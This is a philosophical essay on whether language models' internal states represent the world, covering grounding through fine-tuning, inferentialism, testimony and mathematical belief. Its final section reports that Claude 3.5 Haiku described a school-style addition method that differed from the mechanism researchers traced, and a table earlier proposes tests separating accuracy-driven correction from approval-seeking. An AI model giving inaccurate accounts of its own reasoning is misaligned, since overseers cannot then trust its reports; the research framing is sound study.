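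New names are a bigger problem. Suppose a user asks a model for two sorting programs, and the model calls them Tansy and Bramble and reports that Tansy is faster. Nobody has ever used "Tansy" for this program, so there is no chain for the model to join. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, which is one of Kripke's two ways to fix reference. But stipulating is normally intentional. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem is easy to solve if models have intentions. They might have them according to interpretationism, which attributes attitudes to a system whenever those attitudes explain its behaviour well.

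Someone who thinks that all the meaning comes from people can still explain how some names coined by a model refer to things. Meteorologists list names for hurricanes before the season starts, and the next name on the list refers to the next hurricane because people have agreed that it will. In the same way, a user who asks a model for names may have already decided what they will refer to, leaving the model to supply only the sounds. This explanation is much less plausible if the model coins a name unprompted and keeps using it in notes that no person ever reads.

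### Two conditions for an internal state

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the best-developed case that a model's internal states inherit content. They look for *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents. They distinguish this from sensorimotor grounding, which connects a word to images or movements inside the same system. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding as the answer to his symbol grounding problem, but connecting "dog" to an image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image represent dogs.

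They require two things of a grounded state:

1. **Causal information.** The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. **A history of selection.** Evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

The information condition is so easy to meet that even a photocopy meets it. Coelho Mollo and Millière count a model as one more link in the chain of testimony through which most people have learned about things such as enriched uranium. The model's dependence on people explains how its states came to be about uranium but, in their view, doesn't make them any less about it.

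The argument gets difficult at the selection condition because a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, concerns only language. For the model's states to represent Stanley, they need a function that concerns Stanley.

### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière find such a function in fine-tuning on human preferences. They illustrate it with raters who judge answers only for factual accuracy and a method called direct preference optimisation. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 each. A rater prefers "Canberra". The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

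loss = −ln σ(β[ln(*p*₊/*q*₊) − ln(*p*₋/*q*₋)])

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are its probabilities before this training. The number β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, *p*₊/*q*₊ and *p*₋/*q*₋ are both 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1, *q*₊ and *q*₋ are equal, and training moves *p*₊ to 0.6 and *p*₋ to 0.2, the loss falls to −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.

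Over many such pairs, internal states that carry information about which city is the capital will tend to survive, because they help the model produce the preferred answer. According to the theory, those states now have the function of tracking that fact. When the model gets a capital wrong, a state may have failed at this function and so misrepresented the fact.

Burge's objection that a useful state can be inaccurate has less force for a model fine-tuned by raters who reward only accuracy than it has for animals, because a useful falsehood would get no reward. Real raters also reward tone and helpfulness, so real fine-tuning doesn't select for accuracy alone.

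However, the formula contains only the model's probabilities and the rater's choice, with no information about Australia. If the rater thinks Sydney is the capital, the two answers swap places and the same arithmetic favours "Sydney".

Suppose raters are right about 95 of every 100 questions. A state that followed the facts would match their choices on 95, and one that followed their beliefs would match all 100. If the five errors are random slips, they contain no pattern for the model to learn, and following the facts is probably the easier solution. If they are popular misconceptions, the model can learn them too. So whether fine-tuning selects for the facts or for raters' beliefs depends on the kinds of mistakes raters make, which developers could measure.

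The philosopher Grindrod also objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has content, because simple organisms can represent things and a very impressive system might represent nothing. That seems right, but the argument from fine-tuning still covers only the subjects for which raters reward accuracy. If raters checked answers about medicine but never about geography, the argument gives no reason to think that the model represents where Stanley is.

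### The argument from text prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token training can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of it. If a corpus states the locations of 50 cities using the same 200 sentence patterns for each, memorising every sentence means storing 10,000 items, while storing the locations and patterns separately takes only 250. Training therefore puts pressure on a network to represent what the sentences describe.

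Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose states track the board because that helps it predict legal moves. They restrict the claim to limited domains like this one, where fixed rules connect the text to what it describes. In ordinary text, a sentence may come from an author's mistake, a lie or a fictional plot. To predict what people write about vampires, a network has to store facts about them, and these save as much space as facts about cities.

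Oddly, the theory also implies that examining a finished model isn't enough to decide whether its states have content. We also need to know how its developers trained it and what the raters were asked to reward. In a draft of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fine-tuned model exactly. This will never happen, but if it did, every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks. They still deny that the untrained network's states represent anything, because nothing selected them.

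### Cojocariu's reply: the link belongs to the raters

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training selects some internal states over others and asks what it selects them for. A frog that represents flies also needs to eat them, so it goes hungry if its detector fires at shadows. In fine-tuning, a separate person, the rater, judges the model's answer. She compares it with her own beliefs, which rest on her own contact with the world, and the model receives only a score for a piece of text. Cojocariu therefore argues that the model borrows its connection to the world from the rater and never gets one of its own.

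There are two complaints here, and only one seems serious. Suppose a coastguard trains a pigeon to peck a key when it sees an orange life jacket, and rewards it with grain. The pigeon has no use for life jackets, and the coastguard alone decides what counts as a correct peck. But the pigeon's state can still represent something orange on the water, so a borrowed standard of success doesn't prevent a system from representing.

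The main objection is that the pigeon sees the life jacket but the model doesn't see anything. Cojocariu describes this as the difference between causal ancestry and causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly because it stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas real fires are only among the remote causes of a model's states about fire.

Cojocariu illustrates the lack of coupling with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers' language soon changes to reflect that "outside" is now a lethal near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. The example is less damaging than it looks. A current model would be unlikely to give that advice if the prompt mentioned where the settlers were. Even if it did, its mistake would be to apply beliefs about Earth, or something like beliefs,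 in the wrong place. Cojocariu himself compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, which would still be a map of Earth even though it was useless there.

Coupling also can't be a condition on every representation, because people can represent Aristotle without being coupled to him, and few people who can represent enriched uranium are coupled to it. Cojocariu would answer that people are coupled to other things. A child has met cats before she learns the word "cat", and the word attaches to a connection she already has, which he calls *basic grounding*. Unlike Burge, he doesn't think this connection involves representation, but his requirement, like the individual reading, implies that a system that has never had perceptual contact with anything can't get content from those that have. The dispute over selection therefore becomes a dispute over whether a system that has never perceived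 can get content from others.

### What Burge says about getting content from others

Burge gave the most famous argument that a person's thoughts can depend on other people's words. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), he describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The patient starts to fear that it has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

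Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same history of sensations, in a community that also uses the word "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. The man's fear would be correct there. It would also be a different fear, since nobody in that community has our concept of arthritis. Nothing inside the man has changed, so other people's use of the word must help determine what he is thinking.

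A language model resembles the patient in some ways. It uses the word "arthritis" competently, understands it imperfectly and gets its standard use from a community. The resemblance is less clear in how each responds to correction. The patient accepts the doctor's correction because the doctor knows what the word means, and he would presumably resist a passer-by who gave him a false definition. A model that accepted both corrections would be agreeing with whoever corrected it, not deferring to expertise. An assessor could test this by giving a model true and false corrections and seeing whether it can tell them apart.

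But the example can't show that the model has thoughts at all. Burge starts with someone who plainly has beliefs and fears, and argues about which ones they are. He doesn't use the community to explain how a being without any representations could come to have them.

*Content Preservation* (1993) has the same limit. Burge argues there that people are entitled to accept what others present as true, without first checking the source, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He compares communication with memory in a long proof. Memory keeps an earlier step available without adding a premise about how good the person's memory is. Burge thought that hearing someone's words could carry a content from one mind to another in the same way. His later change of mind about perceiving the words concerned only the hearer's justification.

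His principle applies only to messages that the receiver finds intelligible. A hearer has to understand the sentence before communication can preserve its content, so the principle can't explain how a hearer comes to understand anything. It could apply to a model only if the model already understood some language.

Both of Burge's receivers also perceive, and perception could help them in either of two ways. It might only deliver the words, in which case a model that receives tokens has a substitute. Or it might supply concepts that the new word builds on. The arthritis patient, for example, has felt stiff fingers and knows what a joint is, and without that the doctor's correction would mean little to him. Burge's examples don't show which is right, because everyone in them can both hear the words and feel their joints. The examples assume that the receiver can already think, but they include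 no argument that the receiver must also perceive.

### What people born blind know about colour and sight

People who have been blind from birth are the nearest human case, because they learn about colour almost entirely from what others say. *Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes a blind child named Kelli. When told to look up, she reached up with her hands, so for her "look" meant exploring by touch. But she also understood a good deal about other people's sight, and hid a toy when asked to make sure that her mother couldn't see it.

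Adults born blind can also reason about colour as well as recall facts about it. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Bedny and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but that both groups reasoned in much the same way about why things have the colours they do. For example, both judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and gave similar explanations.

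Text contains at least some of this information. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) used word vectors, derived only from patterns of word use, to predict how blind and sighted people would match colours with adjectives such as "cold". The vectors helped to predict both groups' ratings.

These studies are strong evidence against one form of the individual reading, which says that a thinker must perceive a property to represent it. When a blind woman says that stop signs are red so that drivers will notice them, she is talking about the colour of stop signs, and what she says is true, even if she lacks the full concept of red that sighted people have.

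The comparison fails at a crucial point, because a blind person lacks one sense and a text-only model lacks all of them. Kelli had never seen anything, but she had held toys, put them away and found them again. She could learn that a pocket hides a toy from her mother because she already knew about toys, pockets and where people were standing. A blind person can also touch a chair described as red. The text-only models that Xu and colleagues tested fell short on every sensory dimension, not just vision.

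So the evidence from blind people is consistent with a moderate version of the individual reading, on which a thinker must perceive something but can get the rest from others. Testing that version would be easier if we knew how much of what blind people learn from language depends on their other senses. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) contains a hint. Blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about the size, shape and skin texture of animals, which touch can also reveal, but much less about colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest of these properties to put into words. If blind people had simply been remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

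Kim and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't rely on touch. They think blind people mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can conclude that they have fur without having felt a bat or heard one described.

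## Assessing inference as a route to objectivity without perception

Blind people who infer that bats have fur are reasoning with concepts they already have, such as *mammal* and *fur*. Some philosophers think reasoning also gives concepts their content in the first place. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a word or internal state means what it does because of how it connects to other words or states, especially in reasoning. If so, a text-only model's states might get content from the way the model reasons with them, even though it perceives nothing.

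### What "red" permits and forbids

*Inferentialism* is a version of this view that the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed from the work of Wilfrid Sellars. It concerns the inferences people *ought* to make, since people often overlook what follows from their own words. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom works through the sentence "The swatch is red". Anyone who asserts it takes on a *commitment*, and they have an *entitlement* to that commitment if they have good enough reason for it.

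| Relation to "The swatch is red" | Example |
|---|---|
| A speaker who asserts it must also accept this | "The swatch is coloured" |
| A speaker committed to it can't be entitled to this | "The swatch is green" |
| A speaker entitled to this is also entitled to it | "The swatch is vermilion" |

Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Let Inc(*p*) be the set of claims incompatible with *p*. Then *p* entails *q* if

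Inc(*q*) ⊆ Inc(*p*)

Suppose every swatch is vermilion, crimson, green or blue. "Red" rules out green and blue, and "vermilion" rules out both of those and crimson. Because "vermilion" rules out everything that "red" does, "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red". The reverse fails because a red swatch might be crimson. This explanation doesn't mention what the colours look like.

A parrot can make the same sounds as someone who says "The swatch is red". Brandom denies that the parrot has claimed anything, because it doesn't grasp what else the claim would commit it to. A language model does much better, since it can say that a red swatch isn't green and explain why. But it may produce the right sentences without being committed to any of them. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* takes this view, treating chatbot output as simulated assertion and arguing that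 sophisticated behaviour alone can't show otherwise.

### Being right and being taken to be right

If the players of a language game make its rules, whatever they all accept might seem to be correct by definition. Brandom tries to avoid this result by comparing two claims:

1. The swatch is red.
2. I am now entitled to claim that the swatch is red.

A speaker who can properly assert the first claim can usually assert the second. But different things rule them out. "Rational beings never evolved" rules out the second claim but not the first, since a red thing could exist in a world without speakers. Now suppose there is no swatch, but something stimulates the speaker's optic nerve exactly as a red swatch would. That rules out the first claim but not the second. So the first claim isn't about anyone's evidence or opinions, even though people's practices gave the sentence its meaning.

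People sustain this difference by keeping track of one another's commitments. Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, describes two "books" that each speaker keeps on the others. Suppose Ana says that the capital of Australia is on the coast, because she thinks the capital is Sydney. Ben records the commitment in one book as Ana understands it, as a claim about Sydney. He records in the other what he thinks she has actually committed herself to, namely that Canberra is on the coast. Ana keeps the same two books on Ben. Each can therefore treat the other as wrong by a standard the other hasn't recognised, and each can find out that the mistake was their own.

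However, the second book records what *Ben* takes to be correct, so comparing the two books only compares Ana's opinion with his. Scorekeeping seems to explain how people come to have the idea of an objective fact better than it explains what makes Ben right about Canberra. Brandom replies that he wants to explain what people are doing when they give facts authority over their claims, and that he doesn't use facts to explain the practice. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that this produces enough objectivity, and Brandom concedes that there is room for dispute.

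His account also includes perception and action, which can leave someone with commitments that they themselves consider incompatible. If Ana drives to Canberra to swim in the sea, she will find no sea, whatever Ben thinks. A system without perception or action could keep both books perfectly and still learn of its errors only from other speakers.

### Whether reading can replace looking

Sellars called a step from one claim to another a "language-language" move. Concepts like *red* also need *entry moves*, in which a speaker goes directly from seeing a red swatch to calling it red. Brandom uses "hyperinferentialism" for the view that relations between claims fix all conceptual content by themselves, and he finds it plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts. His own "strong" inferentialism builds in the need for entry moves by treating the circumstances in which people properly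 apply a concept, including perceptual ones, as part of its content. *Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* likewise holds that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

When a text-only model goes from "The Seine has flooded the quays" to "The quays are wet", it makes a language-language move. Reading gives it entry moves only for text. The model can report that a prompt is in French without inferring this from another claim, and the report can be wrong. So on Brandom's terms the model has a plausible route to empirical concepts of words, spellings and languages, but no comparable route of its own to *flood* or *red*.

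A model that can't make the entry move, from perceiving something to describing it, might be able to rely on people who can. In Brandom's account, people can inherit an entitlement from someone else's assertion and use it as a premise. A blind woman who learns from a friend that a swatch is red can infer that it will clash with a pink sofa, although she can't make the entry move herself. The requirement therefore seems to apply to the community that uses the concept as a whole. A model could benefit from this only if it counts as a member, which brings back the question of whether it makes commitments at all. The model has something like the inferences but lacks the entry move. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things would make a crude version of that move without drawing any inferences from it.

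### The roles that text can teach

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models have probably learned a good deal of conceptual role. They first try to show that meaning doesn't depend entirely on reference. "Justice" has no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to anything, but people understand both. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, print them too small to see, or replace them with radio tags inside the envelope. People can classify these cases without having considered them all before, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a new way to pay, the concept of a stamp also changed slightly, without anyone having to redefine it.

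On this view, whether a model grasps *stamp* depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so researchers have to examine those states. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar position to Pavlick (2023).

Piantadosi and Hill expect text to reveal conceptual roles because people used those roles to write it. They compare this to a result in the study of dynamical systems, where researchers can sometimes reconstruct a system with many dimensions from measurements of just one. A swinging pendulum is a simple case. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, but suppose an observer records only positions:

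| Pendulum | Position a moment ago | Position now | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm | 3 cm | Right |
| B | 4 cm | 3 cm | Left |

Two pendulums can be at the same position but moving in different directions, and an earlier reading of each shows which way it is moving. A long record of how people use "stamp" might likewise show relations that no single sentence states. The comparison makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a fixed rule relates a pendulum's position to its state, while writers choose what to mention.

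Piantadosi and Hill also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often leaves room for a zinc ion in the right place, although it has never been given one. AlphaFold thus infers something hidden, but it learned from the measured shapes of real proteins, so its success is weak evidence about what a network can infer from what people write.

"Meaning without reference in large language models" doesn't claim that language models have the whole of human meaning. It treats reference as one optional part of a concept's role and compares the octopus on the telegraph cable to people who didn't yet know that water is H₂O. Those people had a meaningful concept of water even though they lacked part of it. This is a good answer to the claim that text-only models have no meaning. It is less helpful about objective representation, which requires a definite way the world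 must be for the state to be accurate. The example of "perpetual motion machine" shows that one term can lack a referent when the terms around it, such as "machine" and "energy", are about something. It doesn't show that *every* term in a network could lack one.

### One network, many worlds

Inference faces the objection Newman raised against Russell, that pure structure is compatible with too many different worlds. Vermilion and crimson are kinds of red, emerald and lime are kinds of green, and no swatch is both red and green. If we swap "red" with "green", "vermilion" with "emerald" and "crimson" with "lime", the same inferences are permitted and the same combinations are forbidden. A learner therefore can't work out from these inferences which family of words applies to blood and which to grass.

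Adding the sentence "Blood is red" rules out reinterpreting "red" on its own, but not reinterpreting the whole vocabulary together. Suppose "blood" stands for grass, "red" stands for green things, and the other words change to match. "Blood is red" is still true, since it now means that grass is green. All the sentences together fit this reinterpretation as well as they fit the usual one.

Fixing what a few words refer to is enough to undo much of this. If something ties "vermilion" to vermilion things, then "red" must refer to the family that contains vermilion, which also settles "crimson" and "green". Only "emerald" and "lime" could still be swapped, and fixing either would settle all six words. Piantadosi and Hill report that the language models Patel and Pavlick tested needed only a few grounded examples to align their structure with the real one, but those examples supplied something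 the text hadn't.

The philosopher Ned Block built fixed points into conceptual role semantics from the start. As Millière and Buckner explain, his 1986 formulation places the conceptual role between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. A defender of the models could count tokens as inputs and text as behaviour, but this would give a model fixed points only in text, not in physical things such as grass or blood. A more promising reply is that the people who wrote the training text supplied the fixed points, if a model can inherit reference from them. Inference would then explain how a system might use and extend a connection to physical things that other people's perception established, but it wouldn't be a separate route to objectivity about those things.

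Millière and Buckner list further problems that would remain even with fixed points. If meaning depends on the whole network, changing one part could change every meaning in it. Piantadosi and Hill welcome the fact that credit cards altered *stamp*. But on a strict version of the view, two people who disagree about credit cards would have different concepts of a stamp, so they couldn't disagree about stamps. It is also unclear whether correlations learned from text amount to inferential roles or only imitate them.

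### An anti-representational reading of language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, draw a very different conclusion from Brandom's theory. They think the theory suits language models precisely because the models don't represent an external world. The only possible connections they find between the models and the world are training text, human feedback and conversation, and people can alter all three. If developers replaced every "Apples are red" in the corpus with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-colored.

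This example shows that the connection is easy to corrupt, not that there isn't one. A child who had read only doctored books about penguins would have false beliefs about them. A visual system that receives light from a good hologram represents an object that isn't there. The deception produces error in both cases, which it could not do unless the child and the visual system were representing something.

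Arai and Tsugawa also propose a *consensus theory of truth* for chatbots, on which people and models establish what is true through their interaction. They interpret a low rating from a human as a sanction, much like the disapproval that enforces norms among speakers. But suppose every rater preferred the answer that apples are rainbow-coloured. On this theory, that answer would be true, and the distinction between being right and being taken to be right would disappear. Brandom designed his account of incompatibility to protect that distinction, so he would have to say that the raters and the model are all wrong about apples.

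In a footnote, Arai and Tsugawa concede that text-only models fit hyperinferentialism rather than Brandom's strong inferentialism, but say that this makes no difference to their analysis. It matters a great deal to an assessor, because if hyperinferentialism works only for some mathematical concepts, it can't explain what "apple" means when a text-only model uses it.

### Davidson's triangle

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that other people help resolve underdetermination, through a process he called *triangulation*. When a child learns to say "table", the cause of the response could be the table, the light coming from it or the pattern on the child's retina, all of which lie on a single line from the table to the child. A teacher who sees the same table is at the end of another line, and the two lines cross at the table. Each person reacts to the table and to the other's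 reactions, which also lets the child discover that a response was wrong.

A text-only model and the woman in Paris triangulate poorly on the river, because she responds to the river, the model responds to her words, and they share only the conversation. They could triangulate properly on a paragraph that both can read, and correct each other about whether it contains a spelling mistake. On Davidson's picture, as on Brandom's, the model is therefore better placed to have thoughts about text than about rivers. Its training might connect it to the Seine through earlier writers, but it can't react to the river alongside anyone now.

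### What Burge's criticism rules out

Burge thinks philosophers in this tradition demand far too much when they claim that an individual can represent physical things objectively only if it can also represent some of the conditions that make such representation possible. Coliva describes several versions of this claim. P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans required abilities such as telling how things seem from how they are. W. V. Quine required language with the means to say "some" and "all", and criteria for counting something as the same thing again. Davidson required language, communication and beliefs about one's own beliefs. Frogs and human infants have none of these abilities, but perceptual psychologists attribute perceptual constancies to many animals and to infants. So if Burge is right about constancy, these abilities can't be necessary for objective representation.

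Coliva objects that Burge sometimes criticizes claims about thought as if they were claims about perception. Evans set conditions for *thinking* about a particular thing, and he could allow that a creature perceives things without meeting those conditions. Similarly, Brandom claims that inference is necessary for conceptual content. A frog that perceives a fly without having the concept *fly* is therefore not a counterexample to either view.

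Even where the criticism succeeds, it refutes only one of two claims:

- **Necessity:** whatever represents the world objectively can reason about it.
- **Sufficiency:** whatever can reason in the right way represents the world objectively.

The frog represents without reasoning, which shows that inference isn't necessary for representation but leaves open whether it is sufficient. An assessor therefore can't cite Burge's defence of animals and infants as evidence against a language model. His anti-individualism is more relevant. It holds that many thoughts about physical things depend on causal relations to the environment, which is a reason to doubt that inference alone is enough for thoughts about rivers. But this doubt comes from the same need for fixed points that Newman's argument exposes, and other people may be able to supply those fixed points.

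### Why constancy may not be enough either

Adams and Maher criticize Burge from the opposite direction. Drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, they argue that a constancy mechanism by itself doesn't represent anything. Shivering functions to indicate a drop in the body's core temperature, and Burge doesn't count shivering without a drop as misrepresentation. A size constancy indicates something further away, beyond the retina, but they see no reason why distance should turn a malfunction into an inaccuracy. They don't think variation in the stimulus makes the difference either. A sphere, unlike a cube, has much the same outline from every side, yet nobody would conclude that people represent cubes but not spheres.

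Adams and Maher's argument about spheres is weak, because the image of a sphere still grows and shrinks with distance, and the light on it changes. Their second argument is better. If a window should be shut but is open, someone else has to shut it, so the window is subject to the standard only in a derivative sense. A man who tells himself to keep his mouth shut can change his own behaviour when he fails. They hold that a system has content of its own only if it is subject to a standard of accuracy in the way the man is subject to his. This means that it must be *able* to change its behaviour in response to inaccuracy, though it needn't detect every mistake. A constancy mechanism that regularly gets the size of distant objects wrong can't correct this, so on this view its errors are inaccuracies only to an observer.

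Perceptual systems may be more flexible than that. People who wear goggles that shift the scene sideways miss when they reach for things, but after practice they reach accurately again. Adams and Maher could reply that the correction belongs to the whole person, who reaches, misses and tries again. They accept that constancies represent when part of a suitable larger system, and that system needn't be very intellectual. Some evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for alarm calls when no predator is there, and reward correct calls. If so, the infants' visual experiences might count as genuine representations because the troop holds them to a standard.

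### What would count as self-correction in a model

Fine-tuning looks a little like the training of infant vervets, since raters reward some answers and penalise others. But a young vervet adjusts its own calls after a punishment, while developers run an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, which is closer to outside intervention than to self-correction. The weights are fixed in ordinary use, so any self-correction has to occur in the model's activity and output during a task.

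Suppose a model has said that Stanley's longest days are in June. Later in the same conversation it reads a table in which the sun sets hours later in December than in June, and nobody comments on the conflict. A model that holds its claims to a standard of accuracy should withdraw the claim about June without being asked. It should also revise whatever it inferred from that claim, such as the direction of the noon sun. A researcher has to rule out a less interesting explanation for each of these behaviours.

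| Behaviour | Less interesting explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model withdraws a false claim without an objection | It follows the most recent text | Put the reliable evidence first and a careless remark last |
| It revises the consequences too | It has learned a familiar group of sentences | Use an invented town with its own sunset table |
| It corrects itself when the user liked the error | It has learned that users usually like corrections | Make clear that this user will rate any correction badly |

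The last row tests whether a model corrects itself for accuracy or for approval. A model that stopped correcting itself whenever a correction would lower its rating would be following the rater's standard, while one that continued would be treating its claim as wrong by some other standard than the rater's reaction. Researchers could then use probes and interventions to check that the new answers came from a change in the model's state for Stanley and not just from a habit of apologising.

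Consistency alone wouldn't be enough. An editor who notices that a character's scar has switched cheeks will correct the manuscript, although there is no face to check. A text-only model might likewise only be making its statements agree with one another. A better test would give the model twenty travel articles, all copied from one mistaken source, and a single automatic log of sunset times in Stanley that contradicts them. Someone who cared only about agreement among texts would side with the articles. If the model accepts the log's times because the log depends on the sunset while the articles depend on one another, it is judging its claim by how things are in Stanley rather than by what most people have written.

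## Judging beliefs about mathematics and code

No record depends on the number 95 in the way a log of sunset times in Stanley depends on the sun, because numbers don't reflect light, make sounds or push on anything. When someone works out that 36 + 59 = 95, no signal has reached them from any of the three numbers, so there is no distal cause for a perceptual constancy to recover.

A belief about a sum can be right or wrong whatever stimulation the believer receives, so it fits the definition of objective representation, as long as "the world" includes what mathematics is about as well as physical things. Burge's explanation of error fits such beliefs less well. In perception, a healthy system can go wrong because the setting is abnormal, as when the white card is removed and the dark surface looks white. But no setting can make 36 + 59 equal 85, and someone who gets that answer has probably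 forgotten to carry the 1 or trusted a person or book that was wrong.

### Benacerraf's problem and three ways round it

In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf described a conflict between mathematical truth and mathematical knowledge. "At least three primes lie between 10 and 20" looks like the same kind of sentence as "At least three cities lie on the Seine". If it is, numbers make the first sentence true just as cities make the second true. But people know about the cities because somebody has been in causal contact with them, and nobody has had such contact with a prime.

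Neither mathematicians nor text-only models have ever been in contact with numbers, so lack of contact can't be a reason to deny content only to the models. It is harder to explain how anyone's mathematical beliefs have content.

Exempting such beliefs from the threshold would remove an objection, but it wouldn't show that they represent anything. The narrow reading already exempts them, because a belief about 95 isn't a sensory state. A random generator that happens to print "36 + 59 = 95" is also exempt, even though it doesn't represent numbers.

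Conceptual role might supply the missing content. It works best for logical words such as "and", which seems to need only two rules:

- From "A and B", infer A, and infer B.
- From A together with B, infer "A and B".

A thinker who reasons this way seems to understand "and", even though there is no object called *and* to be in contact with. But not every set of rules gives a word a meaning. In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with the rules that A implies "A tonk B" and that "A tonk B" implies B. Anyone who accepted both rules could infer from "snow is white" that the moon is made of cheese.

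Inferential role also determines the meaning of number words better than that of colour words. Swapping "red" and "green" throughout a vocabulary preserves the inferences, but "red" then applies to grass instead of blood. If "1" stands for 2, "2" for 4, "3" for 6 and so on, then "1 + 2 = 3" means that 2 + 4 = 6, which is still true, and every other true sum stays true as well. Many philosophers of mathematics aren't troubled by this change in reference, because they think arithmetic is only about a structure, and the even numbers have that structure too. If they are right, a thinker's inferences could fully determine what its statements of pure arithmetic mean.

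The swap fails when somebody counts, because "There are 2 cups on the table" would then mean that there are four. This is part of the appeal of basing number concepts on perceived quantities and counting. Infants and many animals can tell a larger collection from a smaller one even when experimenters vary the size and spacing of the items, which looks like a constancy. But this ability is approximate and can't distinguish 95 things from 96, and looking at collections couldn't establish that there are infinitely many primes.

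Counting is exact, but requiring a thinker to count doesn't clearly exclude a text-only model, since a prompt contains words and commas to count. A stricter view would require the thinker to see or feel collections of things. If seeing or feeling them helped much, models trained on images should reason better than text-only ones. Chalmers (2023) reported in *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* that image training sometimes gave a small advantage and sometimes none on tasks that both kinds of model could do. This is weak evidence against the stricter view, since the models were early and the comparison wasn't specifically about mathematics.

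### Burge on mathematical thought

Burge takes the first option without reducing mathematics to role. In a passage of *Origins of Objectivity* that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he requires causal relations to the environment for "empirical representational states as of the environment". A belief about primes isn't such a state. He still thinks mathematics has a real subject matter, and argues that fully understanding reasoning commits a person to the existence of infinitely many mathematical entities.

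He allows for *de re* thoughts about numbers, which fits his later definition. That definition requires a thinker to represent something without describing it, and to have a competence for attributing properties to it without inference. People can understand the description "the number of primes below 1,000" without knowing that it picks out 168, but most adults can tell at once that three is odd. The definition doesn't require the competence to be perceptual. A model might have it for small numbers, although a correct answer alone wouldn't show whether the model had used it.

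According to the Encyclopedia, Burge treats "2 + 2 = 4" as a reason for itself, so anyone who understands and believes it needs no further evidence. For a conclusion reached by inference, the thinker must also understand why the inference preserves truth. Justification therefore depends mostly on understanding, but Burge's account does not explain how to find out whether a machine understands anything.

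Burge's term "a priori" describes where a belief gets its support, not how the thinker came to understand it, as Begby explains in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays. A student may need a diagram to grasp a theorem in geometry, and her warrant for believing it can still be a priori. So the claim that mathematical knowledge is a priori doesn't imply that a system without senses could acquire it. That conclusion needs a separate argument, such as the one for pure thinkers.

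### How one model added 36 and 59

Researchers can at least examine how a model gets its answers. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company traced part of the process by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The model might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might have used the method that children learn at school. It did neither. Two paths ran in parallel:

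1. **Rough size.** Some internal features responded to numbers near 36 and near 60, and together they activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Other features responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They activated a feature for sums that end in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The model then combined the two results. The nearest candidates that end in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, which are 7, 3 and 13 away from 92. So 95 fits best, even though the rough estimate was wrong by 3. If the rough estimate had been 89, 85 would have fit best, which is a testable prediction about the mistakes such a mechanism would make.

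When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied with the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They had traced a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a model's account of its reasoning as a report of its internal states. The mismatch doesn't show that those states represent nothing, since people also use methods they can't describe.

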